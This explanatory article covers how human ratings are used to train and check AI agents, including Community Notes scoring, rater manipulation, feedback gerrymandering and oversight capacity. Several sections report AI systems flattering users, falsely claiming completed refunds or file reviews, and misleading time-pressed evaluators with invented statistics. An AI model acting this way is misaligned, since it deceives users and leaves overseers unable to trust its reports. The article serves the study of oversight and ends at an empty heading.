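The short apology gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the message without an apology. That message would have won if the developer had not included the long apology as an option. The short apology may be a sensible compromise, but the developer is using a voting rule they did not deliberately choose.

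One alternative is to train separate models on the ratings of different groups. Ali and colleagues did this, and the models trained on women's ratings improved 3.4 percentage points more than those trained on men's. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each individual rater a reward function. To avoid learning each one from scratch, it fits a small set of shared components, then estimates how much weight each person puts on them. One component might reflect brevity and another warmth. A jury of these simulated raters can then decide between outputs. This preserves individual differences, but the developer still has to choose the jury. Even with separate models, the agent needs a single decision when its action affects everyone, as when it publishes a note under a post.

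A developer can also keep one model but have it predict a range of scores. If half of the raters would give an output 6 points and half would give it 0, an ordinary reward model might give it 3 and rank it above an output that everyone would give 2. A model that predicts the whole distribution lets a cautious developer choose the second output. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their model detected where the two goals conflicted, and penalising outputs with a wide spread made it much less likely to favour complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. However, comparisons alone may not be enough to determine the spread, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad". The developer also can't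 tell from a wide spread whether raters have different values or some of them weren't paying attention.

The simplest option is to leave the disagreement in the training data. When Ali and colleagues trained on every individual rating, toxicity fell about 53% more than when they trained on majority votes. Part of the benefit may have come from more training examples, since a majority vote turns several ratings into one.

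### Bridging and the Community Notes formula

Bridging looks for outputs that people with opposing views both approve. The best-known example is the formula that X uses for Community Notes, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced under the scheme's earlier name. It predicts each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

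The rater intercept is high for people who are generous to every note. The factors represent viewpoint. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they differ. Raters don't have to state their politics, because the algorithm infers the factors from who rates the same notes alike. The note's score is its intercept, which is the helpfulness that remains after these adjustments.

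Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, the rater intercepts are zero, and the raters on the two sides have factors of +1 and −1. Note A is popular with one side, which supplies most of the note's raters. Both sides moderately like note B.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with factor +1 | 90, average rating 1.0 | 50, average rating 0.75 |
| Raters with factor −1 | 10, average rating 0.1 | 50, average rating 0.75 |
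| Plain average | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note intercept (score) | 0.25 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.0 for one side and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1 for the other. The formula attributes most of the note's support to its factor, so another thousand supporters from the same side would barely raise its score. A note must score at least 0.40 to be published, so note B passes and note A fails, even though note A has a much higher average rating.

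The actual algorithm also pulls all the estimates towards zero, and it pulls intercepts five times as strongly as factors, so it explains ratings by viewpoint first. The pull also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the current version changes a note's score about as much as adding nine ratings that show no helpfulness. With 100 ratings, note B's score would fall from 0.45 to 0.45 × 100/109, or 0.41, and the note would still pass. With 50 ratings, it would score 0.38 and fail.

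Laprevotte points out that a favourable rating can disqualify a note. Note B needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40. If the 73rd rater marks it "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5 and is above the overall mean, the score drops to 0.398 and the note no longer qualifies. He proposes instead to publish a note when its support from both sides is at least as strong as for several notes already published, and the opposition is no stronger. Under that rule, an extra favourable rating could never count against a note.

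Bridging did better than a simple vote in early surveys. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by the bridging formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the old rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". The researchers had used the same survey, with only 38 notes, to choose between algorithms, so chance probably inflated the chosen algorithm's result somewhat. In a later survey the reduction was 26%.

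The formula can only bridge divisions it represents. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division besides left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on this second axis and 11.7% of those with the most. Adding the axis to the formula wouldn't automatically get more of the most divisive notes published, because they scored low with and without it. It would show that they had strong support from one side of a division the current formula ignores.

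For training, Li and colleagues suggest predicting how different types of users would rate a new note, estimating its intercept from those predictions, and using that as the reward. This suits public statements on contested subjects. It is a poor way to decide whether a refund followed the shop's policy, because people of all political views may approve of refunds they aren't owed.

### Raters who misreport their preferences

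Once raters know their answers influence an agent, some may try to get more than their share of influence. In the apology example, those who want no apology could pretend to prefer the long apology to the short one. If slightly more than a third of them did so, the short apology's average would fall below 60%, and no apology would win.

Averages are especially easy to manipulate. Suppose five raters decide how much credit the agent should offer a customer. Four want $4 and the fifth wants $6, so honest answers average $4.40. But the fifth rater can raise the average to the $6 she wants by saying $14. The median, or middle answer, is $4 either way. It is strategyproof here, meaning that no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting what she wants.

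Strategyproof rules can give poor results when the choices are more complicated. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest rater can make an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But it also proves that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable total benefit, or 20% with five raters. The proof relies on a classic voting result that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can leave nearly everyone with something they don't want.

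The median avoids this problem because the raters are choosing a single amount, and each wants it as close as possible to her own figure. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to agents whose behaviour has many features, assuming a developer can adjust each feature independently. They fit a reward model to each rater's answers, take the median weight for each feature, and choose the agent's behaviour using a cautious estimate of the benefits. Raters may still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain halves each time the number of ratings per person quadruples.

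Another strategyproof rule is to pick a rater at random for each decision and do what she wants. She has no reason to lie, because her answer matters only when she decides. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that this lottery is strategyproof, as is holding a separate vote on each decision. It also shows that a single model can reproduce the lottery's average effect. There is no limit to how badly the lottery can do in the worst case, because it ignores how strongly people feel. If nine raters slightly prefer an option that would ruin the tenth, the lottery will choose that option 90% of the time. On four real datasets, including choices about kidney allocation and chatbot answers, it lost only a limited share of the possible benefit. The researchers can also set a minimum benefit for each person,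 though this lowers the average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary training on pooled preferences can itself be strategyproof, which seems to contradict the apology example. But in their model, an agent trained on a 60–40 split chooses the majority's option about 60% of the time. In the example, the developer optimises the agent until it always picks the highest-scoring message, so a rater can gain by lying to change which message wins. Raters have less reason to lie when the agent follows the split, but such an agent would also treat two customers with the same cracked kettle differently.

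### Feedback gerrymandering

Strategyproof methods protect against dishonest raters, but the person who hands out the tasks can also influence the result. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, November 2026) showed that this person can steer a model even when every rating is honest. The title refers to drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

Suppose Alice is quick to call health advice unsafe and Bob is quick to call political answers unsafe. If Alice rates a political answer and Bob rates health advice, both answers will probably pass, but if they swap, both will probably fail. An auditor who only counts ratings would not notice the difference, because each person rates one answer and each answer gets one rating either way.

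Liu and colleagues assume that the person assigning tasks, whom they call the collector, can see raters' past judgements and the new items, but not how anyone will rate them. The collector can't alter a rating or the training method. Every rater must keep the same workload and every item the same number of raters, with the same mix of demographic groups where the project requires one. The collector predicts each person's rating of each item from that person's past ratings of similar items, then chooses the permitted assignment with the highest or lowest predicted total. The collector has to know what a rater is strict about, because knowing that she is strict about everything doesn't help when the number of items she rates is fixed.

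The researchers tested this on existing ratings by revealing only those that a given assignment would have collected. They used DICES and Road, a collection of 48 people's ratings of the hazards in driving videos. They trained models on the selected ratings and compared them with models trained on ratings from assignments that ignored past judgements. The table shows how much the steering changed the share of new items that a model flagged as unsafe or highly hazardous.

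| Data and direction | Ratings used for training | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations, first split, up | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| DICES, 350 conversations, second split, up | 312 | +5.0 | just above 0 to 12.7 |
| DICES, 990 conversations, smaller set, up | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| DICES, 990 conversations, larger set, up | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |
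| Road, up | 864 | +12.5 | 8.6 to 16.9 |
| Road, down | 864 | −9.5 | −13.7 to −6.0 |

A collector couldn't count on an effect as large as the 63-point change, because a different split of the same conversations produced a change of only 5 points. The training sets are also small, with three ratings per item. With so few ratings, even assignments made with no intent to skew the result can change a model's decisions. In the larger DICES set, models trained on different random assignments disagreed on 13% of decisions on average.

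Further tests on Road confirmed that the collector's power came from knowing who was strict about what. Models steered up differed from models steered down by 7.0 points on a 100-point hazard scale. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers kept each person's strict and lenient ratings but shuffled which videos those ratings belonged to.

Steering takes more changes than falsifying ratings because the collector has to keep every rater's workload the same. In the DICES data, the researchers tried to reverse the majority on one conversation without changing the majority on any other. Wherever this was possible, it took two new assignments for every rating a cheat would have had to falsify.

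The most effective remedy tested was to assign half of the ratings by a public rule that ignores past judgements and let the collector assign the rest. On Road, this cut the difference between the two steered models from 7.0 to 2.8 points without reducing anyone's workload. Requiring each person to rate a fixed number of items from each content group also helped on Road but showed no clear benefit on DICES. Adjusting the models' average scores to match a separate set of reference ratings roughly halved the effect on flags.

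Liu and colleagues recommend that audits record how many ratings each person gives, how a company assigns tasks, and who can see raters' past judgements. A company may have good reasons to use those judgements when assigning tasks, for example to send medical answers to people with a good record of judging them. It could still assign a share of the work at random and check whether a model trained only on that share makes different decisions.

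## Errors that many raters share

A fair way of assigning tasks doesn't help when most raters make the same mistake, and neither do extra raters.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle insists that the shop's policy covers cracked lids, which it doesn't. The agent can agree with her or politely correct her. If 60% of people prefer the reply that agrees, hiring a thousand more raters will only confirm the 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing reply scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher than the correction.

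Training can turn this mild preference into a habit, because the agent learns whatever wins approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an agent that maximises its reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. With only two possible replies, their formula becomes

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(β × difference in score)

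where β measures how hard the developer optimises. The table assumes that the agent agreed with mistaken customers 20% of the time before training.

| Optimisation strength (β) | Replies that agree with the customer's mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Strong optimisation can also help the developer. Suppose the agent has ten ways to correct the customer. Raters prefer the agreeing reply to nine of them by 60 to 40, but the tenth explains the policy so well that they prefer it to the agreeing reply by 99 to 1. The tenth scores about 4.6 points more than the agreeing reply, so training will favour it. The agent must occasionally produce this correction, though, or training will have nothing to reinforce.

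### Agreement with the user

People seem to reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether reward models had picked up the same preference. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

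The researchers tested the effect of optimisation by having a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the final answer sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, but more truthful on the rest. A developer who looks only at the average could therefore see an improvement while the agent gets worse on a third of these prompts.

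Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may believe the mistake in it. If they are right, ratings from users need more caution than ratings from strangers, even though users know better what they wanted.

### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI learned how much damage users' ratings can do when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

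OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. A more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed.

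OpenAI's expert testers talked to the model before its release. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The results of the company's standard tests looked good. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The small number of users who tried the new model before the release also seemed to like it.

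That last check was weaker than it looked because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of rating it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, training on their clicks will make the model more flattering, and similar clicks will then make the trial look like a success. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not come from user ratings. OpenAI overruled the testers and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

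OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when user trials look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, it had also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

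### Confidence, length and polish

An agent can also win approval by sounding confident. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices. The assistant's data lists the feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. The table below shows how often the assistant claimed that this product had the feature, before and after the researchers trained it for immediate customer satisfaction.

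| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the assistant less truthful, but apparently not much worse at working out the facts. When the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the products, its answers still matched the facts more closely than its sales talk did. The models were small, and another language model played the customers who rated them. The experiment therefore shows what happens if raters reward good news they can't check, but not how strongly real people do so.

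AI judges also favor confident language. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), they scored customer-service runs containing phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had done the job. Replacing human raters with an AI would therefore not remove this bias.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long. It also cites a model that learned to write longer answers of lower quality after being trained on a reward model built from votes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. For agents, the length of the run may matter as much as the length of the reply. Advani found that AI judges took longer and more complex sequences of actions as a sign of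 success. A developer could check human raters for length bias by showing them two messages with the same content but different lengths.

Polished messages are poor evidence that an agent did its job. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 simulated customer-service conversations without being told the outcome. They scored satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back. None of the five scores had a correlation with success stronger than 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clear and respectful message is valuable in itself, but an agent can learn to write one without learning to complete a task such as issuing a refund.

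### Claims of success that nobody checks

The *GAUGE* raters found 40 of the 150 conversations satisfying, but the agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of those (57.5%). It failed in 57.3% of all 150, so the raters' satisfaction was no guide to whether the customer got what she asked for. One conversation that broke off mid-task still scored 4.6 out of 7. Forty conversations are too few for a precise failure rate, but the three raters agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79), so there is little reason to expect a larger group to do better. A company that saw only the high agreement might conclude that the ratings were accurate.

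Agents give raters many opportunities to make this mistake. Advani examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs from the successor to *τ-bench*. The agent claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. The rate was only 3% in telecom tasks, possibly because the simulated customer could check the result on her own device.

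Newer models still overstate their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, to review collections of files that easily fitted into their working memory. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

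Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training on ratings caused this. But a rater who reads only the final report can't tell whether an agent's claim to have reviewed every file is true, and will probably prefer that claim to an admission that the agent skipped six files. Training on those ratings would reward the claim even when it is false.

Checking an agent's final result doesn't always expose its false claims. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found false claims of completion from all five models it tested, even in runs that passed every check. For example, an agent may fix a program correctly but falsely report that it ran tests.

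### Persuading evaluators who have little time

In the best-known experiment on misled evaluators, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and compared how people judged them before and after training. In the first task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

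The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built for the task and once with one built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly write simple tests. In all three cases, approval rose while the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers people accepted before training | Wrong answers people accepted after training |
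|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Laziness doesn't explain this, because the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of but failed more thorough ones. The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented statistics that people found convincing.

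Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from ordinary training. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could only increase its reward by sounding correct. In a rerun that gave both models the full passage and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the task descriptions cut short.

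Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say that shortened inputs are common in training and that withholding the passage imitates real raters, who don't have time to read long documents.

The reply doesn't show that standard training made the models misleading, since most developers would try to avoid such severe cuts. It does make the experiment a useful warning about agents, because a rater who sees an agent's final message without its files and actions is in much the same position as that reward model. The critics also accept that optimising for users' feedback has misled people in real products, but think that feedback from hired raters may be safer.

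### Instructions, time and expertise

OpenAI now tells the contractors on Project Lily to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. This should help if raters reward flattery without thinking about it, but not if they can't tell that the flattering answer is wrong. In Advani's tests, AI judges gained little from better instructions, including checklists, step-by-step review and the full task specification. When comparing a false success with a real one, the best combination ranked them correctly at most 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People may follow instructions better, but the AI judges had more information about the task than most raters would.

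More time probably helps most when raters are running out of it. The question-answering evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study used their full three minutes, while the people who wrote the answer key had no time limit. The study didn't vary the limit, so it doesn't show how many errors more time would have prevented. Raters also stop early. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants had about five minutes to check each result from a web-browsing agent. With the ordinary display, those who accepted a wrong result had spent just over four minutes on average.

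Expertise helps only sometimes. OpenAI's testers noticed something that thousands of clicks had not revealed, although they didn't identify it. The participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, yet the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong results. Experts are also no better than other raters at spotting a missing payment if they aren't shown the payment record.

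Developers can also correct the reward after people have rated the replies. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for replies that endorse a false belief by just enough to stop training from making them more common. In the kettle example, deducting 0.41 points would keep the agent's agreement rate at 20%. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and the agent may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

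### Showing raters the files and logs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Raters who see the full trajectory therefore have a chance to catch many failures that the final message doesn't show. For the rest, they would need to check the files, website or database themselves.

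Access to evidence also helps AI judges. Bodhwani and colleagues compared two of them on about 3,700 runs, 40.2% of which had failed. One judge saw only the conversation and rated it as a shopper would. The other also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and was told to put policy and results first. Of the runs the first judge approved, 32.7% had failed, compared with 20.0% for the second judge. The extra evidence may not account for the whole difference, because the judges also had different instructions. The second judge did worse in the comparison with the human raters, where 47.6% of the conversations it accepted had failed.

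In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an AI judge that read transcripts accepted 40% of the changes that had made an agent's work worse. This failure disappeared on another task, where the judge could verify success from the finished work. An agent judging its own work still approved its claims without checking them, even though the evidence was visible.

A log made up of the agent's own descriptions can mislead people. In an early test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. For the kettle refund, raters should see the payment system's response, because a log entry in which the agent reports issuing the refund only repeats what it told the customer.

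### Rating after the consequences are known

Raters can't be misled by a promise once they know whether the agent kept it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the shopping assistant. A simulated customer talked to the assistant, then chose a product or bought nothing. The customer rated the service immediately in one version, and in the other only after learning something about the purchase, such as whether the screen really was 8K.

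Each purchase received a score from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, a product without the required feature scored −1, and a suitable product scored more the closer its price was to the cheapest suitable one. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the average score below zero, so customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Training on the later ratings raised both satisfaction and the average score, which ended above zero. The assistant could no longer gain by raising a customer's hopes, because its claims did not change the product she received.

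Language models played the customers during training, but the researchers also report a study with real users in which the later ratings led to better purchases and higher satisfaction. A shop could similarly ask customers about the agent once a refund should have arrived. It would have to wait for its training data, and some people wouldn't reply. The delay also wouldn't expose every error, because a customer who receives a refund she wasn't owed will be just as happy a week later.

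### Critiques written by AI

A developer can have a language model point out possible faults in an agent's work and let the rater decide which are real. This could save hours on a long trajectory. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the ones raters most need help with.

Raters may defer to a wrong critique. Suppose a rater working alone notices 60% of an agent's errors. If a critique points to the error, she notices 95%, but if it wrongly reports no problems, she relaxes and notices only 35%. The critic has to find at least 42% of the errors for the rater to do better with it than without it. If it finds only 20%, she will notice 47%. The critic is most likely to fall below the 42% threshold on errors that fool both people and AI.

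Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' main experiment shows how this might happen, although it tested a new display rather than written critiques. The display listed each task's requirements and marked whether the agent had met them, with links to the evidence. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green tick. Twelve people judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary one.

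Participants' overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, and they found errors about 40 seconds faster. But they accepted just as many wrong results as with the ordinary display, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from their judgments of correct results. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong result rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, though the size of this rise is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

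This fits the experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied too much on an AI once they had seen its answers. A critique is therefore probably safer if it points the rater to a particular step or record and lets her judge it herself. A developer can measure deference by mixing some wrong critiques in with the real ones, including a few that report no problems in a run with a known error, and counting how often raters accept them.

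## Human ratings as a check on deployed agents

If a reviewer believes a deployed agent's false report of success, a mistake such as a wrong refund goes uncorrected. Companies can have people check deployed agents in four main ways, which differ in when a person makes a decision and how much of the agent's work people must review.

| Check | When a person decides | What people have to look at | Main weakness |
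|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before publication | Before the public sees the output | Everything the agent wants to publish | Good work waits for raters |
| Approval of single actions | Before each risky step | Every step above a set level of risk | People start approving out of habit |
| Takeover | During the run, after an alarm or a call for help | Only the runs that raise an alarm | Some errors raise no alarm |
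| Later review of samples | After the action | As many runs as the company can afford | The harm may already have happened |

A company can combine approval beforehand with review afterward. For example, a shop might have people approve the agent's help pages before customers can read them and any refund above $200 before the money is sent, then review a sample of the agent's other runs the next morning.

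### How many errors reviewers can reach

A busy agent can produce work much faster than people can read it. Suppose the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer needs two minutes per action and spots 80% of the errors she looks at.

| Plan | Hours of review per day | Errors among the reviewed actions | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 333 | 100 | 80 |
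| Review a random 5% | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| Review the riskiest 5% | 17 | 60 | 48 |

Full review would take about 42 people working eight-hour days. If software could rank actions by risk well enough to put 60 of the 100 errors in the top 500, as assumed in the last row, two reviewers would catch twelve times as many errors as in a random sample. There would still be 52 uncaught errors, 40 in actions that nobody reviews and 12 that the reviewers miss.

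Random checks are still useful because they can reveal that the ranking has stopped working. Suppose the shop also checks 100 of the 9,500 low-risk actions at random each day, which takes 3.3 hours. Over a month, reviewers will find about 10 errors in these checks if the ranking works as assumed, and about 24 if it is no better than chance.

Two minutes is optimistic for anything longer than a single action. At the 20 minutes per run that *Counsel* required, even the 5% sample would take 167 hours a day.

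### Admission tests and quotas for AI writers on X

X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, so outsiders can study how it uses ratings to decide which notes to show. Li and colleagues argued that AI should be allowed to write notes but only people should rate them, because they think trust in a note depends on who evaluates it rather than who drafts it. They also warned that AI writers could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. X addresses this by requiring AI writers to earn the right to have volunteers rate their notes.

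Miller and colleagues describe three automatic tests that a new AI writer must pass before volunteers rate its work. The tests cover its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must label at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. The third test uses ClaimOpinion, a model trained on volunteers' past verdicts and comments, to predict whether people will find a note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

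None of the tests directly checks whether a note is true, and few applicants failed them. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 5 failed the ClaimOpinion test, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing for review, and 32 went on to submit notes to volunteers.

After admission, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes found helpful − notes found unhelpful) / all eligible notes

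An eligible note has at least ten ratings or a verdict, so a writer isn't penalised for notes that hardly anyone has seen. If a writer has 100 eligible notes, of which people found 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful, its hit rate is 10%. X normally calculates the rate over 14 days, but uses the last 100 notes if that gives a higher rate.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
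| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore multiplies the quota by ten. X also cuts a writer's quota after a bad run, to five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts were "not helpful" and to two if eight of the last ten were. A writer's quota can't exceed five times its recent daily output, unless that would leave it with fewer than five notes.

These rules are strict by human standards. Volunteers find 10.4% of eligible human-written notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

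The formula also gives AI writers a reason to avoid divisive subjects. A note that only one side supports, however strongly, usually stays undecided. It adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator, so a writer can raise its quota by sticking to posts that people on both sides will agree are misleading.

### Deleting notes after a few ratings

The largest AI writer, called the Community Writer, also withdraws notes that are unlikely to be published. Every minute, a program uses the ratings each note has received to estimate whether it still has a realistic chance of publication. The program can delete a note after three or four ratings if its chances are very poor, and it applies a looser threshold for deletion from the fifth rating on. The estimate accounts for the raters' viewpoints, because three rejections from one side are weaker evidence against a note than three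 spread across both sides.

Deletion frees volunteers to rate something else. Deleted notes still count towards the total in the writer's hit rate, so the writer can't use deletion to hide a failure. But deletion gives early raters a lot of influence. If 70% of raters would like a note, there is still a 2.7% chance that the first three will all dislike it. An organised group that rates quickly could do more damage than chance. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters suppressed helpful notes even without automatic deletion.

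### Results for June 2026

Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and run the Community Writer, so their paper describes their own system. They report that between 2 and 29 June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X published, while using 22% of volunteers' ratings. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per published note as all other writers combined.

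Automatic filters reject most drafts before any volunteer sees them. The paper's figures add up to roughly 240,000 drafts, of which the Community Writer submitted about 40,000, so the filters stopped five out of six. X published around 3,600 of the submitted drafts, or about one in eleven, based on volunteers' ratings. Volunteers make the final decision about what appears, but they cannot recover a good draft that the filters rejected.

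This filtering and early deletion partly explain the low use of ratings. The choice of posts may also contribute, because people are free to write about contested subjects that attract hundreds of ratings without producing agreement. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an earlier study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found a similar advantage for AI writers in general. From September 2025 to March 2026, there were 304 ratings per published AI note and 908 per published human note. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

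That lead may not have lasted as AI writers expanded. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that the Community Writer's accounts had a success rate of about 9%, similar to that of other leading AI writers and below that of some of the most prolific human writers. This figure includes deleted notes, so it may not be strictly comparable with the think tank's 18.0%.

Miller and colleagues also report that the number of notes published each day has grown by 86% since AI writers arrived. They compare the four weeks to 1 September 2025 with the four weeks to 20 September 2026. But according to Laprevotte, X also introduced a second scoring model in late 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings, which would have raised the number even without AI. The comparison can't separate the two effects, or show how many AI notes replaced ones that people would have written.

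For 42% of posts with a published note, no human writer had proposed one, which is also hard to interpret. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need for an alternative. But perhaps nobody would have written one anyway, or some volunteers may have stopped trying to compete with the AI.

### X as both writer and referee

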